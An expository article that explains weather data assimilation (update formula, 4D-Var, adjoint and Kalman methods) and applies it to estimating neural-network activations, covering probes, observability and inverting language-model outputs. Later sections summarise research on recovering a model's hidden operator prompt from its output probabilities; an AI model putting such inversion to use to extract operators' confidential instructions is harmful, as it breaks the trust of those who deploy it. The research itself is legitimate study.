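# Data assimilation and the estimation of hidden activations in neural networks

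## How forecasters estimate what they cannot measure, and what is hidden in a network

Data assimilation is the practice of estimating the state of a system by combining a model's forecast with incomplete, noisy observations, each weighted according to its expected error. It developed in weather forecasting. A forecast model needs starting values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid around the globe, but instruments supply only a fraction of them. Balloons, ground stations, aircraft and satellites take measurements at irregular places and times, and the satellites measure radiation, which is not one of the model's variables. In *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences*, Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues (2017) put the state of a large model at around a billion numbers and the observations at around ten million. They write that with so few data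 per unknown, "the model is paramount". It carries information from observed regions to unobserved ones, and has long made up for the lack of routine measurements over the oceans and the Southern Hemisphere.

An artificial neural network also has an internal state, made up of the many intermediate numbers, called activations, that it computes between input and output. Researchers who want to understand or supervise a network want to know what those numbers are and what they stand for. Some of the forecaster's mathematics applies directly, since modern weather assimilation uses the same derivative calculation that trains neural networks. Other parts require conditions that a network may not meet. Because a network is a computer program, anyone who has the program and its input can read off every intermediate value, which nobody can do for the atmosphere. Whether the activations need to be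 estimated therefore depends on what the investigator has access to.

### The update formula

Lecture notes from the University of Reading (2026) list the components of an assimilation system: a first guess and its uncertainty, observations and their uncertainty, a mapping from the model's variables to the observed ones, a forecast model, and a method for combining them. Each has a standard name and symbol.

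The *state*, x, is the full list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. *Data assimilation concepts and methods* (Bouttier and Courtier, 1999), a set of training notes for forecasters, uses "true state" to mean the best representation of reality that the model's variables allow, because the atmosphere has more detail than any grid can hold. The *background*, xᵇ, is the forecasters' estimate before they use the new observations, usually a short forecast started from the previous estimate.

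The observations form a second list, y. An *observation operator*, H, makes the two lists comparable by turning a state into what the instruments would measure if that state were true. For a thermometer between grid points, H interpolates. For a satellite, it computes how much radiation would reach the sensor from an atmosphere with the model's temperature and humidity. The *innovation*, y − H(xᵇ), is the difference between the actual observations and those the background predicts.

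Two matrices describe how wrong each source is likely to be. The diagonal entries of the *background-error covariance* matrix, B, are the variances of the background's error in each variable. The off-diagonal entries are covariances, which measure how errors in different variables vary together. The *observation-error covariance* matrix, R, does the same for the observations. It covers instrument errors, mistakes in H, and what forecasters call representativeness error. For example, a balloon may correctly measure a sharp jump in temperature that the model cannot represent because its vertical levels are too far apart. The mismatch then counts as observation error.

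The *analysis*, xᵃ, is the estimate after the observations have had their effect:

xᵃ = xᵇ + K(y − Hxᵇ), with K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹

Here the matrix H is the linear version of the observation operator, and ᵀ marks a transpose. The matrix K, called the gain, converts innovations into corrections. HBHᵀ is the background's error covariance expressed in the observed quantities, so HBHᵀ + R is the covariance that the innovations should have. BHᵀ contains the covariances between the errors in each state variable and the errors in the observed quantities. Carrassi and colleagues point out that the entries of K are therefore regression coefficients. Bouttier and Courtier derive K by finding the linear correction that minimizes the total error variance. If all the errors are Gaussian, xᵃ is also the most probable state. The remaining error has covariance A = (I − KH)B, where I is the identity matrix.

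The derivation assumes that background and observation errors each average to zero, that they are independent of each other, and that H is close to linear over the range of plausible errors. According to Bouttier and Courtier, the assumption of zero average error is difficult in practice. If the innovations do not average to zero, there is a bias in the model or the instrument, but the average alone is not enough to tell which. Independence fails when somebody uses the background to process the observations before assimilating them, which forecasters call the incest problem. This processing moves the observations towards the forecast, so the innovations look small and the analysis stays too close to the background.

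### One observation and two variables

In the simplest case, the forecaster estimates a single quantity. The background is 10, with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4). An instrument that measures the quantity directly reads 13, with a standard deviation and variance of 1. The gain is K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the innovation is 13 − 10 = 3, so the analysis is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either the background or the measurement.

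We can now add a second variable that no instrument measures. Its background error also has a standard deviation of 2, and the two variables' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, so B has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 4). H is the row (1, 0), because the instrument measures only the first variable. Then BHᵀ is (4, 2), HBHᵀ + R is 5, and K is (0.8, 0.4). The first variable moves by 2.4, as before. The second moves by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and its variance falls from 4 to 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.2.

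H has a zero in the second variable's position, so the observation does not measure that variable directly. Its entire correction comes from the off-diagonal 2 in B. If the correlation had been zero, its estimate would not have changed and its variance would have stayed at 4.

The same mechanism can make an estimate worse when B is wrong. Suppose the errors in the two variables are unrelated but the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.5. The second variable again moves by 1.2, but the correction is now unrelated to its error, so its actual error variance rises from 4 to 4 + 0.4² × 5 = 4.8. The formula for A still gives 3.2, so the system's own estimate of its accuracy shows an improvement even though the estimate of the second variable has become less accurate.

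In the atmosphere, the off-diagonal entries of B have physical causes. Away from the tropics, the Earth's rotation keeps large-scale wind and pressure close to balance, so an error in one usually comes with a matching error in the other. Bouttier and Courtier describe how a single pressure measurement therefore adds a round bump to the analysed pressure field and corrects the wind in a ring around it, although no instrument measured any wind. Estimating B and R from data requires its own methods, since nobody observes the errors directly.

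### Observations spread over time

For observations at a single moment, the analysis xᵃ is also the state that minimizes a weighted sum of two squared distances, one to the background and one to the observations. Forecasters call this minimization 3D-Var, short for three-dimensional variational assimilation. It suits large problems because a computer can search for the minimum step by step without forming K.

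Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, extends the search to a window of time. It seeks the starting state x₀ whose model trajectory best fits the background and all the observations in the window, by minimizing the cost function

J(x₀) = ½(x₀ − xᵇ)ᵀB⁻¹(x₀ − xᵇ) + ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ))ᵀRᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the state that the forecast model reaches at time i when it starts from x₀.

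The first term, Jb, penalizes departures from the background. Because of the factor B⁻¹, the penalty is small where the background is uncertain. It is large for a change that breaks a usual relation between variables, even if each part of the change is small. The second term, Jo, penalizes departures from the observations. For each time i, the model runs forward from x₀ and the observation operator turns the resulting state into predicted measurements. The squared difference between predicted and actual measurements is then added to the sum, with more weight given to more precise instruments.

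Only x₀ can vary, so this form of the method treats the model as perfect. Carrassi and colleagues call it strong-constraint 4D-Var. The weak-constraint form allows for model error at every step. It adds a third sum that penalizes the size of those errors, and it must solve for the whole trajectory instead of just the starting state.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 4D-Var every day. According to *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System, the software divides a 12-hour window into 15-minute slots. The cost function has two further terms, one for model error and one that keeps fast, unrealistic waves out of the analysis.

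With a window of time, the model can link an unmeasured variable to a measured one, as B did in the example above. Suppose the two variables have unrelated background errors, each with a variance of 4, so that B has zeros off the diagonal. Over one time step, the model adds half of the second variable to the first. An instrument then measures the first variable, with error variance 1, and the reading is 3 higher than the background trajectory predicted. That reading depends on the starting state through the row (1, ½), which takes the place of H. BHᵀ is now (4, 2), HBHᵀ + R is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and K is (⅔, ⅓). The starting values increase by 2 and 1, and the variance of the second falls from 4 to about 3.3. The measurement corrects the second variable even though B does not link it to the first, because the later value of the first depends on the starting value of the second.

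Real assimilation systems use this. *ECMWF's 4D-Var data assimilation system* (Andersson and Thépaut, 2008) describes experiments from the early 1990s in which 4D-Var recovered information about the wind from a series of humidity-sensitive satellite measurements. Wind moves moist air, so a state with the wrong wind puts the moisture in the wrong place an hour later.

### Tangent linear and adjoint models

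Minimizing J requires its gradient, the rate at which J changes with each number in x₀. Estimating the gradient by changing one number at a time and rerunning the forecast would take a billion forecasts for a billion variables. The adjoint method computes it with one run forward and one run backward.

A *tangent linear model* is the linear approximation of the forecast model around one particular trajectory. It has a matrix Mᵢ of partial derivatives for each time step, and it carries a small change forward by δxᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢδxᵢ. The *adjoint model* uses the transposes, Mᵢᵀ, to carry sensitivities backward. Given how strongly a result depends on each variable at one time step, it calculates how strongly the result depends on each variable one step earlier. In the example just given, M has the rows (1, ½) and (0, 1). A result that depends only on the first variable at the end has the sensitivity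 (1, 0) at that time, and multiplying by Mᵀ gives the sensitivity at the start, (1, ½).

Bannister, in *Variational data assimilation I*, writes the whole calculation as a backward recursion. In order, the steps are these:

1. Run the full forecast model from a trial x₀, store the trajectory, and compute the misfit yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ) at each observation time.
2. Set an auxiliary list of numbers, λ, to zero just after the end of the window.
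3. Step backward through the window with λᵢ = HᵢᵀRᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ)) + Mᵢᵀλᵢ₊₁. Each step carries the accumulated sensitivities one step back and adds the misfit found at that time.
4. At the start of the window, compute the gradient of J as B⁻¹(x₀ − xᵇ) − λ₀.
5. Use the gradient to choose a better x₀, and repeat.

The linear approximation holds only for sufficiently small changes, so ECMWF's operational system corrects its estimate of the starting state in rounds. In each round, it compares the observations with a high-resolution run of the full nonlinear model, then searches for a correction using the tangent linear and adjoint versions of a coarser model. It adds the correction to the starting state and uses the resulting trajectory for the next round. The manual describes four rounds for each analysis.

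### Kalman filters and ensembles

The Kalman filter processes observations in the order they arrive. It alternates between the update formula and a forecast step, which carries both the state and its error covariance forward in time. If A is the covariance of the analysis error, M is the linear model, and Q is the covariance of the errors the model adds during the forecast, then the next background error covariance B is MAMᵀ + Q. B therefore changes with the weather instead of staying fixed. Bouttier and Courtier give a theorem that the Kalman filter and 4D-Var produce the same analysis at the end of the window if the model is linear and perfect and both methods start from the same information.

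The covariance matrix for a state of a billion numbers has a billion times a billion entries, too many for any computer to store. An *ensemble Kalman filter* replaces the matrix with a set of parallel forecasts, typically a few dozen. Forecasters start them from slightly different states and run them to the time of the next observations. They treat each forecast's difference from the ensemble average as a sample of background error. If members with above-average pressure in one place also tend to have above-average wind in another, the sample covariance between the two is positive, and it goes into K. The update formula then corrects every member, and the corrected members start the next round. The method needs neither a tangent linear nor an adjoint model. Its weakness is sampling noise, because a few dozen forecasts produce many correlations by chance, and forecasters have to suppress those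 between distant points.

Forecasters also combine ensembles with adjoints. According to a history written for its fiftieth anniversary, ECMWF runs several 4D-Var analyses in parallel, each with randomly perturbed observations and model states, and uses the spread among them to provide up-to-date background errors for the main analysis.

### From a first guess to operational 4D-Var

Lewis Fry Richardson published the first numerical weather forecast in 1922, after at least six weeks of hand calculation. It predicted a pressure change of 145 millibars in six hours, about a hundred times too large, because the pressure and wind in the starting state were out of balance. Forecasters later developed better ways to estimate the starting state. Fisher (2015), in *Introduction to Data Assimilation*, credits Gilchrist and Cressman with proposing in 1954 to use an earlier forecast as the background.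 A year later Bergthorsson and Döös corrected the background with weighted innovations from nearby stations and chose the weights statistically. In the 1960s Lev Gandin developed this into optimal interpolation, which applies the update formula with covariances fixed in advance.

ECMWF used optimal interpolation in its early years. By 1986, Andersson and Thépaut write, its scientists were frustrated that the method solved for the analysis in small local pieces and handled large weather patterns badly, and that satellite data brought little benefit. Optimal interpolation needed temperatures, and converting the satellites' radiation measurements into temperature profiles added errors. In May 1991 ECMWF stopped using these profiles in the Northern Hemisphere and the tropics. Variational methods avoid the conversion because H can compute radiation from the model's state.

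Philippe Courtier and Olivier Talagrand demonstrated 4D-Var on simplified models of the atmosphere in 1986 and 1987. The 1988 plan scheduled it for daily use by 1993, which Andersson and Thépaut call a vast underestimate of the work. It also required too much computation until 1994, when Courtier and colleagues published a method that searches for corrections with a coarser model. ECMWF introduced 3D-Var on 30 January 1996 and replaced it with 4D-Var on 25 November 1997 (ECMWF newsletter, 1997). In tests that changed nothing else, forecasts that started from 4D-Var analyses were more accurate than those that started from 3D-Var analyses. Rabier, Jarvinen and colleagues (2000) published the detailed comparison, with a 6-hour window, in *The ECMWF operational implementation of four-dimensional variational assimilation*.

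### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of functions called *layers*. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, adds constants and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the matrix entries, called *weights*, and in ordinary use they then stay the same for every input. A layer's outputs are its *activations*, which depend on the input. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every token.

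*Backpropagation* computes how an output, or a training error derived from it, depends on each weight and activation. It applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, and is the same as the adjoint method. *Machine Learning in Data Assimilation* (Bach, 2025) sets out the principle they share. If a program applies the elementary operations f₁ to fₙ in turn, its derivative is the product of their derivative matrices. Multiplying from the output end takes less computation when there are many inputs and few outputs. 4D-Var is an extreme case, with a billion inputs and J as its only output. Bouttier and Courtier warned in 1999 that writing an adjoint for a complex forecast model can be a lot of work. Neural network software, by contrast, produces the adjoint automatically.

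A *probe* is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, they might record the activations for sentences labelled true or false and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of patterns. It learns the dictionary by training to reconstruct the original activations from as few entries as possible. Researchers then inspect the inputs whose activations use a given entry, hoping to find a recognizable theme.

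A forecaster would call the activations at a chosen layer the state. The later layers, up to the output, act as an observation operator, or as a forecast model if one treats each layer as a time step.

### Four cases

How much of data assimilation applies to a network depends on what the investigator knows and what is missing. Four cases need separate treatment.

In case (a), *exact computation*, someone has the weights and the complete input, so they can run the network to get every activation, up to rounding error. Language models often pick their next word partly at random, but each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step, so a full record of the text is enough to recompute the activations. Nothing needs estimating because the background has no error. In the update formula, this means B = 0, hence K = 0, and observations change nothing. The adjoint is still useful for finding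 which activations an output depends on. Forecasters also do this kind of sensitivity analysis, which involves no uncertainty about the state.

In case (b), *outputs only*, the investigator sees what the network produces but lacks part of the input, the weights, or both. For example, a customer of a commercial language model may read its answers without seeing the instructions that the operator placed before the question. An investigator who has the weights but lacks part of the input still has an exact model and an exact observation operator, which no forecaster has, and could in principle search for the inputs that best explain the output, much as 4D-Var searches for a starting state. This search is harder for text, because words are discrete and a gradient requires small continuous changes. Without the weights, the investigator has no observation operator and must build a substitute, whose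 errors then belong in R. In either situation, the outputs may not fully determine the activations. The estimate then depends on the background and B for whatever the outputs leave open, as it did for the unmeasured variable in the worked example.

Case (c), *fitting to outside data*, arises when a network's hidden state has to follow something in the world. A trained weather network may have to start from today's atmosphere, or a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, may have to track a machine through its sensor readings. The investigator knows the weights and can compute whatever follows from a given state, but has to estimate the right state from noisy measurements of something outside the network. This is the forecaster's problem with a learned model in place of a physical one, and the error terms have their usual meaning. The new difficulty is that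 a number in a network's hidden layer may have no counterpart in the outside system, unlike a temperature in a weather model. Bouttier and Courtier's definition of the true state suggests that the best hidden state would be the one that best represents the outside system. The network may also contain errors that no starting state can remove. Bach notes that networks trained on past analyses also learn the errors of the physical model that helped to produce those analyses.

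In case (d), *unknown meaning*, the activations are recorded exactly, but nobody knows what they represent. Forecasters never face this problem, because each entry in their state vector stands for a definite quantity, such as the temperature at a certain place and height, and they can use physics to write H. The investigator of a network has x but lacks the function that would turn it into something a person can interpret. Probes and sparse autoencoders are attempts to supply that function. The update formula cannot find it, because the formula takes H as given. A probe's readings do, however, resemble measurements in that they have errors, and the errors of two probes may be correlated. The forecaster's methods for estimating and checking observation errors might therefore apply to probes, but this is an inference from the mathematics that only experiments on probes could confirm.

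One investigation can fall under two cases at once. A company that monitors its own language model is in case (a) for the values of the activations and in case (d) for their meaning. A better method of estimating the values would not help the company.

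## What theory says outputs reveal about activations

A forecaster can correct the estimate of a wind that no instrument measured, because the forecast model links that wind to moisture that a satellite did measure. *Machine Learning as Statistical Data Assimilation* (Abarbanel, Rozdeba and Shirman, 2017) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. It treats layer number as time, so moving from one layer to the next corresponds to one forecast step. Training data supply measurements only at the first and last layers, so the activations in between are like the unmeasured variables in a forecast.

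### Training as data assimilation

The cost function appears most clearly in *Machine Learning, Deepest Learning* (2017), a longer draft that the same three physicists had written a few months earlier. For one pair of input and output it is

J = (R_m/2L) Σᵣ [(xᵣ(1) − yᵣ(1))² + (xᵣ(F) − yᵣ(F))²] + (R_f/(N(F − 1))) Σₗ Σⱼ [xⱼ(l + 1) − gⱼ(W(l)x(l))]²

Here x(l) is the list of estimated activations in layer l, layer F is the last, and each layer has N units. The measured inputs and outputs are y(1) and y(F), each with L components. W(l) is a matrix of weights, and g is the network's fixed nonlinear function. With several training pairs, J is the average over them. Each pair has its own activations, but all pairs share the same weights.

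The first sum penalizes departures from the data, and its coefficient, R_m, is the inverse variance of the measurement error. The second sum penalizes departures from the rule that computes each layer's activations from those of the previous layer. Its coefficient, R_f, is the inverse variance of the errors allowed in that rule. Together, the two sums form the cost function of weak-constraint 4D-Var, without a background term and with the network's weights added to the unknowns. Ordinary training corresponds to an infinite R_f because it computes each layer exactly from the previous one.

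J has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Abarbanel and colleagues search for the lowest with a procedure they call variational annealing:

1. Set R_f to zero. Only the data now matter, so the best solution copies the measured inputs and outputs. The hidden activations and the weights have no effect on J, so draw them at random. Do this 100 times to get 100 starting points.
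2. Raise R_f to a very small value, 10⁻⁸ times R_m, and minimize J from each starting point.
3. Multiply R_f by 1.1 and minimize again, starting each search from the solution that the previous one reached.
4. Repeat until the lowest value of J stops changing as R_f grows. Their runs continued until R_f was 10¹⁰ times R_m, which takes about 435 increases.
5. Keep the solution with the lowest J.

While R_f is small, a solution can break the layer rule with little penalty, and good solutions are easy to find. Each increase in R_f enforces the rule a little more strictly, and the search follows the minimum as it moves. A search that began with a large R_f would probably stop in a poor local minimum. According to the longer draft, there is no proof that the procedure finds the global minimum, though the numerical results suggest that it may.

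### What the annealing experiment measured

To test the method, Abarbanel and colleagues built a network with 100 layers of 10 units, ran inputs through it, and added noise with a variance of 0.0025 to both the inputs and the outputs. They then fitted model networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers to between 1 and 100 of these input-output pairs. Many solutions had similarly low values of J when they used one pair, but a single lowest value remained at large R_f when they used ten. They gave the fitted 50-layer network 100 new inputs, and its prediction error fell as the number of training pairs rose from 1 to 10.

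These scores measure the final outputs. The method estimates weights and hidden activations together, and the longer draft describes a twin experiment in which the true activations of every layer were recorded. But the draft reports only the values of J and the prediction errors, so neither paper shows that annealing recovers hidden activations.

There are also reasons to doubt that it could have done so here. A 50-layer model of this size has 4,900 weights, but ten pairs supply only 200 numbers. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves J unchanged. Many different sets of activations can therefore give the same lowest value of J.

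The longer draft's settings create a more serious difficulty, because they leave practically no information about the inputs in the noisy outputs. The weights are drawn from between −0.1 and 0.1, and the function g has a slope of at most ¼. A ten-by-ten matrix with entries that small cannot lengthen a vector, so each layer shrinks the difference between two inputs at least fourfold. Over the 19 steps of a 20-layer network, the difference shrinks by a factor of more than 10¹¹, while the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that always predicted the same output would therefore score about as well as the true network. The shorter paper gives the range −0.1 to 0.1 for the inputs and does not specify the weights, so this calculation may not apply to its results.

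The equivalence is mathematically sound, but it describes training, when the weights are still unknown. In a trained network, the weights are fixed and the layer rule holds exactly, so R_f is infinite and only the input remains unknown. An investigator who also has the input can compute the activations exactly, as in case (a). Otherwise, the question is whether the outputs contain enough information to make up for the missing input.

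### Directions that an observation misses

A system is *observable* if its outputs uniquely determine its state. Mamba is a language model that carries a hidden state from token to token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) examines whether an investigator can work out Mamba's initial state from its inputs and outputs over a limited time.

Suppose a state has two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂. The background estimate of each is 0 with an error variance of 1, and the two errors are uncorrelated. An instrument measures the sum exactly, giving h₁ + h₂ = 3. In the update formula, H is the row (1, 1), B is the identity matrix and R is zero, so K is (½, ½) and the new estimate is (1.5, 1.5). The variance of the sum falls from 2 to 0, while the variance of the difference, h₁ − h₂, stays at 2.

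The estimate fits the observation exactly, but so do (3, 0) and (100, −97). Moving the state along the direction (1, −1) changes the difference between the two numbers but not their sum. The set of directions that don't change the observation is called the *null space* of H. The estimate of 1.5 for each number comes from the background, which was the same for both. If the background variance of h₁ had been 4 instead of 1, the same observation would have given (2.4, 0.6).

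A second observation can help if the state has changed since the first. Suppose h₁ doubles at the next step, h₂ stays the same, and the instrument reads 4. The equations h₁ + h₂ = 3 and 2h₁ + h₂ = 4 have only one solution, (1, 2). If both numbers had doubled, the second reading would have been 6 for any h₁ and h₂ that sum to 3, so it would have added no information.

Rudolf Kalman turned this into a general test for linear systems, which *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) restates. The test uses a stacked matrix with rows H, HM, HM² and so on, where M is the matrix that advances the state by one step. The system is observable if and only if the stacked matrix has full rank, meaning that no direction of the state is in the null space of every row. In the example, the rows are (1, 1) and (2, 1), which give full rank, but when both numbers double, the rows are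 (1, 1) and (2, 2), which do not.

Nonlinear systems can show the same pattern. Abarbanel and colleagues used annealing on a toy weather model with 11 variables. When they measured two of the variables, many solutions fitted about equally well. With four, one solution was clearly better than the others, and with six it was the only one they found.

### From output scores to the final layer

The last step of a language model is close to linear, so the rank test applies to it almost directly. The model multiplies its final activation vector h by an output matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function converts the logits z = Wh into probabilities.

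The vocabulary is much larger than the vector, so there are far more equations than unknowns. If the investigator has every score and the matrix W, and W has full rank, the least-squares solution is

ĥ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

This is the update formula with H = W, equal and unrelated errors in the scores, and a background so uncertain that it has no influence. If the scores have no errors, ĥ equals h exactly.

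For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let h be (1, 2), so that the scores are 1, 2 and 3. The first two scores give h. An investigator who has only probabilities knows the scores only up to a shared constant, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes the constant. The third minus the second gives h₁ = 1, and the third minus the first gives h₂ = 2.

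In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove that d + 1 log-probabilities determine a final vector of d numbers up to a linear transformation, provided that the chosen tokens' rows of W are sufficiently independent. In practice they use about 100 extra tokens, chosen at random, because some rows are nearly dependent. Someone who also has W can undo the transformation and recover the vector.

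The scores determine the vector that enters the output matrix. Just before that step, most language models normalize the vector by dividing it by a measure of its own size. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how normalization places every vector on a sphere, which the output matrix then stretches into an ellipse. Doubling a vector before normalization therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its original size cannot be recovered from them.

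Even when W has full rank, it may be impossible in practice to recover all of h accurately. A *singular value* of W measures how much the scores change when h moves by one unit along a certain direction. Solving for h divides any error in the scores, including rounding error, by the singular value, so recovery is very poor along directions where that value is near zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports such directions in GPT-2 Small, whose final vector has 768 numbers. In descending order, the singular values drop almost to zero from about the 755th onward. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the vector longer, so normalization shrinks all its other components and the model's predictions become less confident.

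### Poorly observed directions can still matter

Directions that hardly affect the scores can still matter for the prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replaced the final vector's component along them with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The scores moved less than under the random changes, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much. Much of the difference between leading candidates lies along these directions. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, "cup" and "glass" may both be likely, and a small change in the difference between their scores can reverse the choice.

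At earlier layers, the same directions appear to carry information about the context. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave two models passages that contradicted well-known facts, then shuffled the poorly observed components among the tokens of each text in layers 20 to 23. On one test set, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%. Shuffling a comparison set of directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, left the figure at 81%. Recall of facts without a passage hardly changed. The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%. Later layers can move information from these directions into others before it reaches the output matrix, so a direction's small singular value in W is weak evidence of its effect when the change occurs earlier in the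 network.

These results are also relevant to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes about 94% of a Llama model's activation space as inert, with no measurable effect on the scores. That figure comes from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, where activations varied appreciably in only 57 to 59 of 4,096 directions. In the forecaster's terms, this covariance is a measurement of B. It shows where activations vary, whereas the null space depends on how outputs respond to changes in activations.

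### Top scores and sampled words

Commercial services often return only the text, or the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. In the three-token example, the third and second tokens have the top two scores. If the service returns only their probabilities, the difference between the log-probabilities still gives h₁ = 1, but h₂ could be any number above 1, because every such value ranks the first token last. If the investigator learns only that the third token scored highest, they can conclude just that h₁ and h₂ are both positive.

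By the same count, 20 log-probabilities from a real model supply 19 differences, which leaves at least 4,077 directions of a 4,096-number final vector without an equation. The ranking still excludes some values, but the background determines the estimate within the remaining range.

A word sampled at random shifts the odds towards activations that made the word likely, but it doesn't provide an equation for them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, measured how much can be learned this way under very favourable conditions. While the language model Gemma-2-2B generated text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. An ideal observer, given the model, the eight directions and the switching probabilities, used Bayes' rule to update the odds after each token of the text. It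 identified the current direction correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Each token supplied about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Choosing among eight equally likely options takes ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, so the observer needed roughly 20 to 40 tokens, and the direction had often changed by then. Estimating a whole layer is harder still, because it involves thousands of continuous unknowns instead of eight options.

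Xu used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much predictions changed. This divergence is also the average evidence that one sampled word provides for the original state against the altered one. Xu's result therefore implies that some directions that barely move the scores should be easier to detect from sampled text than a random direction. This follows from the definition of the divergence, but it applies to detecting a change in a known direction, not to estimating the full vector.

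### Visible text and hidden prompts

A language model's activations are a function of the text, whereas the discussion so far has treated activations as unknown numbers that might take any value. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) used this dependence in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, which they describe as the first study of observability in such models.

They define the state as the window of tokens that the model takes as input. Each new token enters the window and also appears in the output, so after t steps a reader of the output has the last t tokens of the state. Once the output is as long as the window, the reader has the whole state. A reader who also sees the initial prompt has the whole state at every step. The theorem holds for any deterministic network. Only someone who can run the model can compute the activations from the text, so the result is another form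 of exact computation.

The argument fails when an operator places hidden text before the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues call two sequences of internal states indistinguishable if they produce the same words after the same visible prompt. To count these sequences, they ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with 100 different single-token hidden prompts, always choosing the highest-scoring next token. They then looked for the largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text for up to 100 tokens. In other versions, they hid an averaged vector instead of a token, or a setting that controlled how much of the model's last output was fed back to it as memory.

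| Hidden element | Largest indistinguishable share, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable share, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary token | 35% | 20% |
| Average of ten random tokens' vectors | 70% | 15% |
| Size of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

The shares describe the worst case, since they count only the largest group. A model can also ignore a one-token hidden prompt much more easily than a page of instructions, so operators' real prompts may well affect the output more. With a visible prompt chosen to bring out the differences, the largest group in GPT-2 fell to about 1% of 1,000 hidden tokens. Both models are now old, and always taking the top token discards the information in the other scores.

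### Which inputs are compatible with an activation

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), that in standard models that generate text from left to right, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same final vector at their last token. A function that never gives the same result for two different inputs is called *injective*.

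In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set with zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. They also show that training preserves this result, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume. It is still possible to build a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors.

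They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers text from the activations at every position in one layer. At each position, starting from the first, it tries tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovery from the last-token vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions, and notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but that computing it remains difficult.

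The proof applies to real numbers of unlimited precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with rounded activations and found no collisions at full precision or 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. For the prompts hardest to tell apart, the separation per differing token shrank as the texts grew longer.

All of these results concern recovering the text from the activations, whereas the problem in case (b), outputs only, is to recover the activations from the outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the proof from the final vector to the next-token probabilities, showing that two different prompts almost surely give different probabilities. Someone with the weights and the exact probabilities could therefore, in principle, identify the prompt and run the model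 on it to obtain every activation.

This is consistent with the null-space example, where h₁ and h₂ could be any numbers. Suppose instead that the only possible states were (1, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 1). Their sums are 3, 4 and 5, so a reading of 3 identifies the first state, even though H still has a null space. The possible prompts also form a finite list, but a very long one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Many of them give nearly the same probabilities, so a small measurement error can make several prompts fit equally well. Even without errors, nobody can try them all.

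Practical methods recover prompts only some of the time. Nazir and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a language model's prompts from its output probabilities across up to 64 generated tokens. For Llama 2 Chat, the network reproduced 51% of prompts exactly on data similar to its training set, and 13% on a different set of conversations.

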